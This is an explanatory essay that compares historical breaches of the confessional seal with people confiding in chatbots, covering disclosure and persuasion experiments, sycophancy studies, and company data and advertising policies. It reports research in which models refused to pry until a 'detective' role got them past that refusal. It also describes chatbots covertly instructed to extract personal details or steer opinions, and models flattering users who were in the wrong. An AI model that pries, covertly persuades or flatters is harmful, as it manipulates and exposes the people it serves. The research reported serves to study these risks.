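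### Accomplices' names in Portugal

Two centuries later, the Portuguese Inquisition accused confessors of a practice that resembled the Roman one. When a penitent confessed a sin that involved someone else, such as adultery, these priests allegedly demanded the other person's name, refused absolution without it, and passed it to a superior, who could correct the offender in private. Unlike in the Italian scheme, the priest collected the name and used it himself instead of sending the penitent to a court.

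Melo (2023), in *Uma multidão de escritos*, traces the dispute through the Inquisition's files and finds very little evidence for the first accusations. In 1739 the Inquisition's agent in Porto wrote that, about three years earlier, two missionaries had forced penitents to name their accomplices. He recalled hearing of some punishments that followed, but had not looked into them because he found the whole story absurd. Another inquiry, in 1744, apparently produced no concrete accusation either.

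In May 1745 the head of the Church in Lisbon nevertheless condemned the practice, and three days later the inquisitor-general gave the faithful thirty days to denounce any confessor who engaged in it. That July Pope Benedict XIV backed both men, calling the breach of the seal scandalous and confirming that the Inquisition could try these cases. A papal act printed in the *Magnum Bullarium Romanum* in 1754 also assigned the Inquisition the trials of confessors who asked for accomplices' names and denied absolution.

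Two archbishops then rebelled. Miguel de Távora of Évora said that careful inspections had found no such error in his diocese, and released his people from the duty to denounce priests to the Inquisition. Inácio de Santa Teresa of the Algarve did much the same ten days later. In June 1746 Benedict upheld the ban, including automatic excommunication for anyone who taught or defended breaking the seal, but conceded that the Inquisition would have jurisdiction only over priests who taught the practice as doctrine.

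Neither side was a neutral witness, since the Inquisition was claiming new powers and the archbishops were defending their own courts. According to Melo, the Inquisition also tolerated, and may have paid for, a campaign of illegal pamphlets against the bishops. Of 37 printed texts from 1746 and 1747, only two had the proper licences. Miguel Rodrigues, who worked for both the patriarch of Lisbon and the Inquisition, printed the rest in secret. Many carried the name of a Madrid printer who had been dead for 26 years. In October 1746 the Inquisition summoned Lisbon's printers and, with Rodrigues present, forbade them to print anything without its permission. Only one printed text took the bishops' side.

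The pamphlets directed the accusation at the Jacobeia, a strict devotional movement whose members examined their consciences often and owed complete obedience to a spiritual director. Such a movement might well have produced priests too eager to correct people. But one of the few specific charges, that the bishop of Coimbra discussed confessed matters with his own confessor, came from a priest who had heard it from a colleague and could not remember which one.

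If the charges were true, the priests combined gatekeeping with exposure. Asking for the name did not in itself break the seal, but passing it on did. Even a priest who told no one the name but spoke privately to the accomplice would have broken the purpose limit. Melo also cites better-documented breaches elsewhere, including Prosperi's finding that Jesuits in Goa, Portugal's colony in India, revealed confessions for the inquisitors' use in the sixteenth century.

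Like penitents in the Portuguese affair who named an accomplice, people who tell a chatbot about an infidelity, a quarrel or a relative's drinking also describe someone who hasn't consented to it. Benedict's ban protected accomplices by keeping their names out of the conversation, which works even if the listener later proves untrustworthy.

### Peter the Great's order of 1722

The Russian Orthodox Church also practises confession to a priest, though it doesn't answer to Rome. In 1722 Russia went further than any Catholic court when a supplement to Peter the Great's rules for the Church legally required priests to report anything treasonous they heard in confession. According to *Who and When Decided That a Priest Must Not Disclose What He Hears at a Confession?* (2019), an article on an Orthodox website, this covered crimes the penitent was only planning, including mutiny and attempts on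 the emperor's life. The article also says that before Peter's reign, priests who disclosed a confession had faced serious punishment.

The order grew out of an older practice of using confession to test loyalty. *Good for the Souls* (Kizenko, 2021), a history of confession in the Russian Empire, describes how the state hunted religious dissenters in the 1680s by checking who had stayed away from confession. In 1684 the government demanded lists from the priests of Yakutsk in Siberia. Two laymen who refused to confess were imprisoned in irons. Aleksei, a dissenting priest also put in irons, soon decided to go to confession. Handbooks from the end of the century suggested that confessors ask officials' wives whether they and their husbands had plotted to kill their sovereigns.

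People found ways round the lists. Kizenko mentions men who claimed to be away at work, families who left town during Lent, and penitents who bribed priests to record a confession that never took place. Some dissenters said they had committed sins so terrible that the Church had to bar them from Communion for years, which spared them from taking it in a church they rejected. The lists recorded only attendance at confession, but that was enough to single people out for questioning.

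It is much harder to establish how many priests obeyed the order of 1722. The Orthodox article says that they disliked being police informants, but they may have obeyed anyway. Police files can prove that a particular priest informed on a penitent, but they can't show what share of priests did, because those who kept quiet created no documents.

Kizenko argues that the order did not make Russians automatically distrust confession, and that the state's interest may even have made the sacrament more important to them. Overall rates of yearly confession were highest in the last decades of the nineteenth century. But the law required people to go, and a man who confessed his drinking every Lent could still keep quiet about what he thought of the tsar.

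This was exposure to the state, and it required priests to break the seal. It was the only one of the five abuses in which a confessor broke the law by being discreet and conscientious. Kizenko recounts a similar, later case. During the criminal cases around the oil company Yukos, Russian investigators called in the priest who had heard the confession of one of the defendants, Aleksei Pichugin, although Russian law by then protected the seal. The priest chose to speak on Pichugin's behalf.

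### Confessors at court

A king's confessor had one important penitent, who had the power to start a war. Prosperi notes that many European monarchs kept special "counsellors of the king's conscience" to help them reconcile politics with morality. Cosimo III of Tuscany instead wrote to the Inquisition in Rome for advice on how to govern his subjects' sexual behaviour and reduce abortions.

Some Catholic moralists taught that a prince's confessor should raise the duties of office, such as choosing good ministers and governing justly, even if the prince did not mention them. They reasoned that rulers were seldom innocently ignorant of these duties and that subjects copied their rulers' faults. On that view, almost any decision of state could come up in confession.

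The Jesuits supplied many of the court confessors and knew that this made them enemies. In 1602 the head of the order, Claudio Acquaviva, instructed these confessors to keep to matters of conscience and stay out of political business. They were to live in a Jesuit house instead of at court where possible, and not to use their position to obtain favours for other people. But matters of conscience could not always be separated from politics. Whether a Catholic ruler could make peace with Protestants, for example, was a question of both conscience and foreign policy.

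The historian Robert Bireley, himself a Jesuit, studied these confessors during the Thirty Years War (1618–1648). The best known is William Lamormaini, who became confessor to Emperor Ferdinand II in 1624. He strongly supported the Edict of Restitution of 1629, which ordered Protestants to return Church property and hardened their resistance. In 1635, Ferdinand agreed to a peace that shelved the edict, despite Lamormaini's opposition, after other theologians told him he could do so in good conscience. Bireley also found that Jesuits at different courts gave conflicting advice, which counts against the old Protestant charge that the order ran Catholic Europe through the confessional.

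The confessors could steer a ruler without breaking the seal, and this is the hardest of the five abuses to prove. Their letters to and from their superiors in Rome record what they wanted and what they said they had advised, but not what a ruler as devout as Ferdinand would have done with a different confessor, or with none. His decision to ask several theologians in 1635 suggests one practical defence, since an adviser who knows a person's secrets has less hold over someone who also consults others.

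Governments worried about this influence whether or not anyone could measure it. Jesuit Restoration 1814 (2014), a website on the order's history, recounts that Portugal's chief minister, the Marquis of Pombal, expelled the Jesuit confessor from the palace shortly before Benedict XIV died in 1758. Pombal accused the Jesuits of wanting power, gold and land. The confessor's regular private access to the royal conscience was reason enough to remove him, even without evidence that he had repeated a secret.

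## Experiments: why people confide in machines and whether it lets others steer them

In experiments, researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots, so that the groups start out alike, and then compare what people in each group say, believe or do. The letters of court confessors do not allow such a comparison. Researchers have learned a good deal from these experiments about why people confide in machines and how well machines persuade, but they have barely tested whether knowing a person's secrets makes a machine more persuasive.

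### Why people open up to a machine

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. If someone mentioned their mother, it might ask to hear more about the family. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room soon after she started typing to it.

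Later experiments suggested that people confide in machines partly because they expect less judgement from them. In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues had an animated figure interview people about personal matters. They told some participants that a computer controlled the figure and others that a person did. Those who believed a computer controlled it reported less fear of disclosing things and showed sadness more openly. But people who believe nobody is listening can be mistaken when a company is storing the text.

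The other reason is reciprocity, the habit of answering one confidence with another. Youngme Moon found in 2000 that people told a computer more about themselves after it had displayed some information about itself. In a 2018 experiment, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner tested whether confiding in a machine does people any good. A person wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a chatbot. Those participants benefited from talking about their feelings as much as the others did. People who defend confession as a source of comfort could reasonably cite that result.

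### Chatbots designed to pry

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested which conversational style draws out the most personal information. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of twelve chatbots, made by pairing each of three downloadable language models with each of four sets of standing instructions. The first set left the chatbot ordinary. The second told it to ask for personal information in every reply, and the third told it to help first and then ask. The fourth also told it to offer sympathy, promise confidentiality, and tell short stories about other people with similar troubles. Participants knew only that the study was about their experience with a chatbot.

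The models refused to collect personal information when the researchers asked outright. They complied once the instructions gave them a role such as "detective".

Software then counted the personal details in each conversation. To find people who had given false details, the researchers compared what participants typed with the recruitment website's records. They confirmed 40 cases.

| Chatbot | Personal details collected | Confirmed cases of false details |
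|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | fewest, often close to none | 3 |
| Asks directly | most | 16 |
| Helps first, then asks | about as many as the direct one | 17 |
| Sympathizes and reassures | more than the ordinary one, fewer than the other two | 4 |

Participants complained of discomfort in about a third of the conversations with the direct chatbot, which questioned them bluntly. One said, "I felt like I was being interrogated". Nobody complained of discomfort with the sympathetic chatbot, and participants trusted it as much as the ordinary one, although a few found its stories inauthentic.

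Zhan and colleagues call the sympathetic approach clearly the best. It did not collect the most information, but the software counted false details along with true ones, so the count overstates the blunter chatbots' lead. A company that wanted reliable information without alarming its customers would probably choose the sympathetic approach. The promise of secrecy protected penitents, but the sympathetic chatbot used it as one of its techniques for getting people to disclose information.

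People also disclosed far more in conversation than on a form. When the researchers asked a separate group to enter personal details in return for a more personalized chat, 24% gave any, compared with more than 90% of the people who talked to one of the three prying chatbots. The most common disclosures were age, hobbies and country, so the experiment is good evidence that chatbots can collect facts that identify people, but weaker evidence that they can get people to confess an affair or a crime.

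Some disclosures are careless. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews, a subject on which many have something to hide. Some participants could edit the transcript afterwards, and some of those also had software that highlighted names, places and employers and suggested vaguer wording. The software led people to remove identifying details without making their answers less useful. People who edited without it sometimes made their transcripts more revealing by adding new details. Yet all the groups felt about equally in control of their privacy, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to what they have disclosed.

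### Memory and shared experience

Memory features and friendlier personalities could both encourage disclosure, but the evidence so far is modest.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), a team at Google DeepMind, asked people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The 992 who finished were in three groups. One group's chatbot started afresh every day, another's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the third's had a profile of the user drawn from a long questionnaire on their personality, habits and life events.

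People felt closer to the chatbot each day, and they felt this just as much when it remembered nothing. They also reported that their conversations were becoming more intimate, again at about the same rate in every group. Software that counted disclosures in the transcripts gave a slightly different picture. The count rose by 0.156 a day without memory and by a further 0.096 with it. Over the four steps from the first day to the fifth, that makes:

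without memory: 4 × 0.156 ≈ 0.6 more disclosures

with memory: 4 × (0.156 + 0.096) ≈ 1.0 more disclosures

Memory may therefore lead people to reveal more without noticing. But Akbulut and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and they made many comparisons, so one could easily look meaningful by chance. The overall difference between these two groups also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

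After five days, participants in all three groups found it more acceptable than before to share intimate information with an AI, and they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than a friend or an expert. But the study had no group that went without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from participants answering the same questions twice or guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

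*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) took reciprocity further. Its chatbot asked people about a career worry and invented five characters who had supposedly been through something similar, and the user picked one to talk to. A computer science student worried about jobs might get a young researcher who had struggled to break into the field. Among the 170 people in the final analysis, those with an invented companion felt more rapport than those whose chatbot had no character or only made general remarks such as "I've felt that too".

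Choosing the character may have caused some of this effect, because the group whose chatbot had no character did not get a choice. The experiment also mainly measured rapport, so it does not show whether people told the invented companion more. Still, the trick was easy to perform, and it depended on the user disclosing a worry first.

### Does knowing someone help to persuade them?

Two lines of research from 2025 seem to disagree about whether personal data make a chatbot more persuasive.

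Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, sex, education and political party. GPT-4 with these facts had about 81% higher odds of moving people towards its side than a human opponent without them. In other words, if the human had an even chance, GPT-4 had a chance of about 64%:

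1.81 ÷ (1 + 1.81) ≈ 0.64

GPT-4 had a clear advantage over humans when it had personal data, but no clear advantage without it. These results do not settle whether the data made the difference, though they are often taken as proof that it did, because both compare GPT-4 with people. Settling the question requires comparing GPT-4 with the data directly to GPT-4 without it.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger series of trials, with nearly 77,000 people. According to Akbulut and colleagues, tailoring arguments to a person's demographic details or initial opinion had only a small effect compared with how the developers trained the model and how they told it to argue. They also cite work by Sandra Matz and colleagues, who found that messages were more persuasive, for instance in advertising, when ChatGPT matched them to people's personalities. The two findings could both be right,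 since knowing that someone is anxious may help a good deal in selling them insurance even though knowing their age is little help in choosing an argument about immigration.

To test what makes chatbots persuasive, some of the same researchers set language models against ordinary people, professional fundraisers and champion debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The persuaders tried to change the opinions of people in Britain on public policy, in typed conversations lasting about 14 minutes. The models moved opinion 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary people did, and 4.6 points further than the debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes.

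The models' main advantage was the amount they could write. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how much people's views changed than the number of accurate claims. People were also poor at telling which claims were false.

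The same team tested whether this would get people to give money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with the AI raised donations by about 21 pence and one with a professional fundraiser by about 7 pence.

None of this required private knowledge. The persuaders were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary how much the persuaders knew about the other person. A chatbot can evidently persuade people without hearing their secrets, at least on subjects where it has plenty of facts to cite. This power differs from a confessor's. Knowing someone's secrets may still add to it, but these trials can't show by how much.

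The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. The effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Most persuasion experiments pay people to discuss a chosen subject. In everyday life, a company that wanted to influence its users would have to wait for the subject to come up, or raise it and risk users noticing.

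Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 American voters. They built a chatbot service and had participants use it for a month to get used to it. Participants who already used an AI could bring a summary of their preferences from it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

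| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% range for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The hidden campaign mostly failed to reach its audience, despite payments for at least ten conversations a week and, later, extra prompts to talk about the economy. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never came across it.

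To estimate the effect on people who did get the argument, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the extra share of people whom the secret instructions had reached, which was 51%:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, probably in part because the hidden argument was shorter. In a typical conversation where the chatbot raised basic income, it spent about 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 words of argument in the open conversation. People also answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, which favoured it. The hidden campaign had a larger effect among people whose chats had offered an opening for the argument in the last 24 hours, but this comparison is less reliable because people's own behaviour decided who was in that group.

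The hidden campaign made people slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it, though they did not trust it or use it any less. A company that tried this would risk losing customers for very little gain.

This is reassuring about politics but less so about personal advice. Few people ask a chatbot about basic income, whereas someone who writes about a failing marriage has already raised the subject and wants advice. A side experiment in the same study suggests that a chatbot has more influence when the conversation is already about the subject. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later.

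Bringing up the subject does not make people believe whatever a chatbot tells them. Akbulut and colleagues cite a study by Ethan Landes and others in which people seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. They also cite one by Lennart Luettgau and others in which people who had a 20-minute conversation with a chatbot later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. According to that paper's title, the advice did not improve their well-being.

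### Approval, apology and absolution

The best evidence on personal advice comes from experiments on flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models approved of what users had done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers had been judged wrong by other forum members. The models still took the writer's side 51% of the time. Companies have since replaced GPT-4o and some of the other models tested, so the present rate may be lower.

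Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being in such a quarrel and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

| | Belief in being right, with approval | Willingness to make amends, with approval |
|---|---|---|
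| Imagined quarrel, friendly or neutral style | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as from a person or an AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Making amends here included apologizing, trying to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour. The effect was much smaller for real quarrels, probably because people already had firm views about them. It did not depend on whether the reply sounded warm or whether people thought a human had written it. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of participants apologized or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50% after approval.

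The researchers had no neutral group because, when they tried neutral replies, people often read them as approval. The figures therefore don't show how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. If most of it comes from criticism, that would suggest a chatbot willing to disagree can do some good, and an agreeable one merely misses the chance to.

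Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also explain in the study's preprint that they deliberately chose fairly minor conflicts, to limit distress and sensitive disclosures. The results therefore provide little evidence about people who have done something serious, such as hitting a child or emptying a parent's bank account.

A confessor could back up his disapproval by refusing absolution, whereas the chatbot in these experiments had nothing to withhold. A priest might therefore get more apologies, but nobody has tested this by randomly assigning penitents to strict and lenient confessors. The effect is also uncertain because the Milan records show that some penitents avoided strict priests.

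The experiments help explain why people seek kinder advisers. Participants rated the approving replies as better, trusted them more, and were 13% more willing to come back for advice. They often described the approving chatbot as objective or fair when it had only repeated their own view. Unlike a parish priest, a chatbot company that trained its product to disagree might lose customers to one that did not.

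Nobody needs to plan this kind of steering. If a company trains a chatbot on the replies that users like best, the chatbot will become more flattering, and users will become less willing to apologize to people outside the conversation, such as a sister or a colleague.

### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they tested different things.

| Experiment | What the chatbot had to go on | What the researchers measured | When |
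|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | mainly what a stranger typed | opinions on policy | at once, then 5 to 10 months later |
| Velez and colleagues | the user's view on basic income, and any preferences brought from another AI | opinion on basic income | after eight weeks |
| Akbulut and colleagues | nothing, a questionnaire, or up to four earlier chats | closeness, disclosure, response to advice | daily for five days |
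| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | the user's account of one quarrel | willingness to make amends | at once |

Most studies of tailored persuasion gave the model facts such as age and party, which are only a rough guide to what will convince a particular person. A confessor, by contrast, knew what a man was ashamed of and which excuses he had used before. We can infer very little from the weak results for demographic data about what a chatbot could do with that kind of knowledge.

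On a public question, a chatbot can cite many facts that the user has never heard. In a family quarrel it has only the user's version of events, so it can hardly overwhelm the user with information. But it can tell users whether they behaved well, which may be what they most want to know. The flattery experiments measured the effects of agreeing with users, which is easier than changing their minds.

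Effects look larger when researchers measure them immediately. They faded in the work on expert persuaders, so every result here that rests on a single sitting may overstate the lasting effect. This may matter less for confidants, because people return to them. No trial has yet tested whether the effects of repeated personal advice add up over months or whether people get used to the advice and discount it.

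### The missing experiment

Hardly any of these experiments gave a chatbot a person's real intimate history. Akbulut and colleagues came closest, and their results don't suggest that such knowledge is a powerful tool for steering people. After the first session, people with a personalized chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice than people with an ordinary one. The wording of the chatbot's instructions probably caused this, because it also happened in the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember yet. By the end of the week, the memory group accepted slightly more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions in an unrelated puzzle, though this was another unplanned finding. Akbulut and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hannah Rose Kirk and others, in which giving the AI access to earlier chats made people see it as more of a friend but had no effect on their emotional health.

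Five short conversations on set topics are a poor substitute for two years of confidences. A better experiment would start with people who already have long chat histories and agree to let researchers use them. The researchers would run the chatbot on their own computers, as Zhan and colleagues did, so that no company received the data. They would then divide the volunteers into four groups:

| | Chatbot gives balanced advice | Chatbot quietly favours one option |
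|---|---|---|
| Without the user's history | group A | group B |
| With the user's history | group C | group D |

The advice should concern a real but harmless choice, such as which of two equally good free courses to take. The researchers would record what people actually chose, and ask again some months later whether they had kept to it. The extra power that comes from knowing someone would be:

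(D − C) − (B − A)

Each letter stands for the share of that group choosing the favoured option. B − A is how far biased advice moves people when the chatbot has no information about them, and D − C is how far it moves them when the chatbot has a lot. If the two are equal, the history makes no difference to steering. Adding a pair of groups whose chatbot has only the user's age, job and town could show whether any difference depends on secrets or whether ordinary facts are enough to produce it.

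Such a trial would need about 3,100 people across its four groups, roughly as many as Velez and colleagues recruited, to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting an effect half that size would take about 12,500. Recruiting that many people would be difficult when every volunteer has to hand over their private conversations, and the people with most to hide would stay away.

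The chatbot companies would not have that problem, because they already hold the histories and could compare different versions of a chatbot on their own users. Nobody else would learn the result unless the companies published it.

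## Company documents and leaks: what happens to a stored conversation

Companies that hold people's chat histories publish privacy policies and help pages on what they may do with those chats. These documents are good evidence of what a company permits itself to do but weak evidence of what it actually does, which outsiders learn mainly from reporters and security researchers.

### A message about a husband's debts

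Suppose a woman with a free account and default settings types "I think my husband is hiding debts" into a chatbot.

If she is using ChatGPT, OpenAI stores the message along with the time, her account details and the general area she is in. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on 18 May, allows the company to monitor anything users type in order to prevent fraud, crime and misuse. The conversation stays in her account until she deletes it. Google would keep a Gemini conversation for 18 months, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), unless she changed the setting to three months, three years or no limit.

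Her message is unlikely to be flagged, but the software that looks for forbidden requests creates its own records. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, if the software flags a conversation with Claude as breaking the rules, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the software's scores for up to seven. Anthropic could therefore still have a score marking a conversation as suspicious five years after deleting the text, when nobody could check whether the software had been right.

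People read some conversations too. Google has human reviewers, some employed by contractors, rate a portion of Gemini's replies and suggest better ones. It disconnects the chats from users' accounts before contractors see them, and asks users not to type anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Clark (2023), a product manager at Meta, explained in *Privacy Matters* that Meta also uses both people and software to review chats with its assistant, Meta AI.

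Disconnecting the account does not help much if the woman has named her husband and his employer. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers routinely saw details that identified users, and the reporters identified at least one person from the material.

All four companies may also use her conversation to train their models, adjusting them to give better replies. She can turn this off in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Clark wrote that Meta does not train its AI on private messages between friends and family unless someone in the chat shares them with the AI. If the woman pastes in her husband's messages and asks what he is hiding, Meta can train on them without his knowledge. When Meta AI can't answer a question, Meta passes the message and the user's region to selected partners.

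Google warns that Gemini's memory feature may use sensitive information from earlier chats to personalize replies. If the couple share an account, the husband might ask about holidays and learn of his wife's suspicion from the answer.

The kind of account matters as much as the company. King and colleagues found that companies generally don't train on business customers' conversations unless the customer agrees. But if the woman uses ChatGPT through her employer's business account, the employer's administrators may be able to read what she wrote.

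OpenAI may also disclose personal data to other companies while negotiating a merger or sale, and may transfer it to the new owner. By contrast, a priest who left a parish did not pass on to his successor what parishioners had confessed.

### What deletion leaves behind

When the woman deletes the conversation, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days unless it has security or legal reasons to keep it longer, such as a court order. It may also keep a copy that it has already separated from her account for training.

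Google's main exception is for chats that human reviewers have seen, and it keeps copies of these for up to three years even if the user deletes the chats from their account. Anthropic removes a deleted conversation from its storage within 30 days and does not use it to train future models, but it can't remove the conversation from models it has already trained. If users allow training, Anthropic may keep their data for up to five years in a form that no longer identifies them.

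The private modes have exceptions too. Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours and may have people review them for safety. If someone turns off the setting that saves chats but later sends feedback about a bad answer, Google collects up to 24 hours of their Gemini conversations and may keep the material for three years.

In May 2026 Meta announced a stricter mode, Incognito Chat. According to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, even the company can't read these conversations. The mode applies only when users choose it.

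| Ordinary consumer account | ChatGPT | Gemini | Meta AI | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage if the user does nothing | until deletion | 18 months | as long as Meta needs it | no fixed limit |
| Use in training | yes, unless turned off | yes, unless turned off | yes | yes, unless turned off |
| Use in choosing advertisements | yes, on the Free and Go plans | no | yes, in most regions | no |

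### The Stanford study, and what has changed since

King and colleagues at Stanford analysed 28 documents from six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these companies had nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The researchers hand-sorted the contents of the policies in force in May 2025, mostly using categories from California's privacy law. They didn't use language models because they considered them unreliable.

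The researchers concluded that all six companies appeared to train on conversations by default. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in the chatbot itself, because the company's written policies did not cover training. Details were often scattered, and the researchers needed six documents to work out what OpenAI did. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from users' chats before training on them.

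The study is less clear about how long companies keep conversations. Its summary table lists Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, but the researchers conclude in the text that all six companies kept at least some chats that long, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks. Both could be true if the table describes ordinary chats and the text includes exceptional ones. The researchers were reading policies, so they could not check whether companies deleted what they promised to delete.

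Anthropic used to train on consumer conversations only if users opted in. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes how the company reversed this in August 2025, so that it could use conversations unless people turned the setting off. Anthropic (2025) presented the change as a choice and used a pop-up window to ask existing users to decide by 8 October 2025. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. This was more notice than most changes of terms get, but it still moved the burden onto people who wanted to keep their chats out of training.

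King and colleagues also wrote that Google gave no clear way to opt out, although their own table lists one. Google's current notice explains how to opt out. Turning off a setting called Keep Activity stops Google from training on future chats, but it also disconnects Gemini from services such as Google Workspace, which includes Gmail. People who use Gemini to search their email therefore have a reason to leave the setting on.

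The biggest change is advertising, which ChatGPT did not have when the researchers collected the policies.

### Advertising comes to ChatGPT

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that it would test advertisements in the United States on its Free plan and on Go, which cost $8 a month. The company promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them users' data. It also said it would not show advertisements to people it believed were under 18, or place them near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics".

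The test began on 9 February. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, OpenAI charged $60 for every thousand views and required advertisers to commit at least $200,000. That would buy:

200,000 ÷ 60 × 1,000 ≈ 3.3 million views

In updates to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced advertising pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March and said it had launched ads in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by 11 August. It also reported in March that the test had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads, but it published no figures.

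OpenAI matches advertisements to ChatGPT conversations, according to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* as of October 2026. An advertiser submits an advertisement, the web page it links to, and hints about the conversations it would suit. OpenAI's software compares these with what the user is discussing and shows the winning advertisement, with a label, below ChatGPT's reply. If the user has personalization turned on, the software can also draw on past chats, saved memories and earlier reactions to advertisements. A user who declines personalization still gets advertisements based on the current topic and limited details such as general location and device type, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*.

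Under these rules, the woman worried about her husband's debts might see an advertisement for a loan. OpenAI accepts some advertisers in health and financial services, and its list of sensitive topics includes personal health, mental health and politics, but not debt or marriage. The list gives examples and may not be complete, so the company could be treating her message as sensitive anyway.

The order of the ads could matter to her. In February OpenAI said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant ad first. By October it was also considering each advertiser's bid. A lender that earns interest from worried people can usually outbid a charity that gives them free advice.

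The promise about sensitive topics covers where advertisements appear. It leaves unclear whether something a user wrote about an illness in March can help select an advertisement beside a recipe in June. But OpenAI states in its privacy policy that it doesn't process sensitive data to infer users' characteristics, which may rule this out.

Advertisers could learn roughly what a user was discussing without seeing the conversation. Suppose a firm shows one ad to people asking about hidden debts and another to people asking about mortgages, and links each ad to a different web page. The firm could then infer a visitor's topic from the page they land on. OpenAI says it has safeguards against narrow targeting, which would make this harder.

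Advertisers may also send data to OpenAI about what people bought, so that it can measure whether the advertisements worked. OpenAI shares cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners to promote its own products elsewhere. The Keyword reported that OpenAI turned on marketing cookies by default for free users, but not for Plus and Enterprise subscribers. People who have heard only that their chats stay private may not expect these practices, though none of them amounts to selling a conversation.

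The hardest promise to check is that advertisements don't influence answers. OpenAI says the two run on separate systems. Outside researchers could look for any influence by asking the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and comparing the replies, but they might miss a small bias that appeared only in certain conversations.

### Zoë Hitzig's resignation

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned as the test began. In a guest essay for the New York Times that week, she wrote that people had confided in ChatGPT partly because they believed it had no hidden agenda. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, but she warned that advertising built on those confidences could manipulate people in ways nobody yet knew how to understand or prevent.

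Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's principles but worried that later ones would not, because advertising revenue would give the company a strong incentive to override its own rules. She thought this had happened at Facebook. She suggested that businesses profiting from AI could subsidize free access, that an independent body with binding powers could provide oversight, or that a trust or cooperative could control users' data.

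OpenAI says that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue and doesn't try to maximize the time people spend in ChatGPT. It also argues that advertising pays for access for people who can't afford a subscription. Free users can avoid ads if they accept fewer messages and lose some features, such as image generation. OpenAI has a good commercial reason to keep these promises, since customers who feel betrayed can move to Gemini or Claude.

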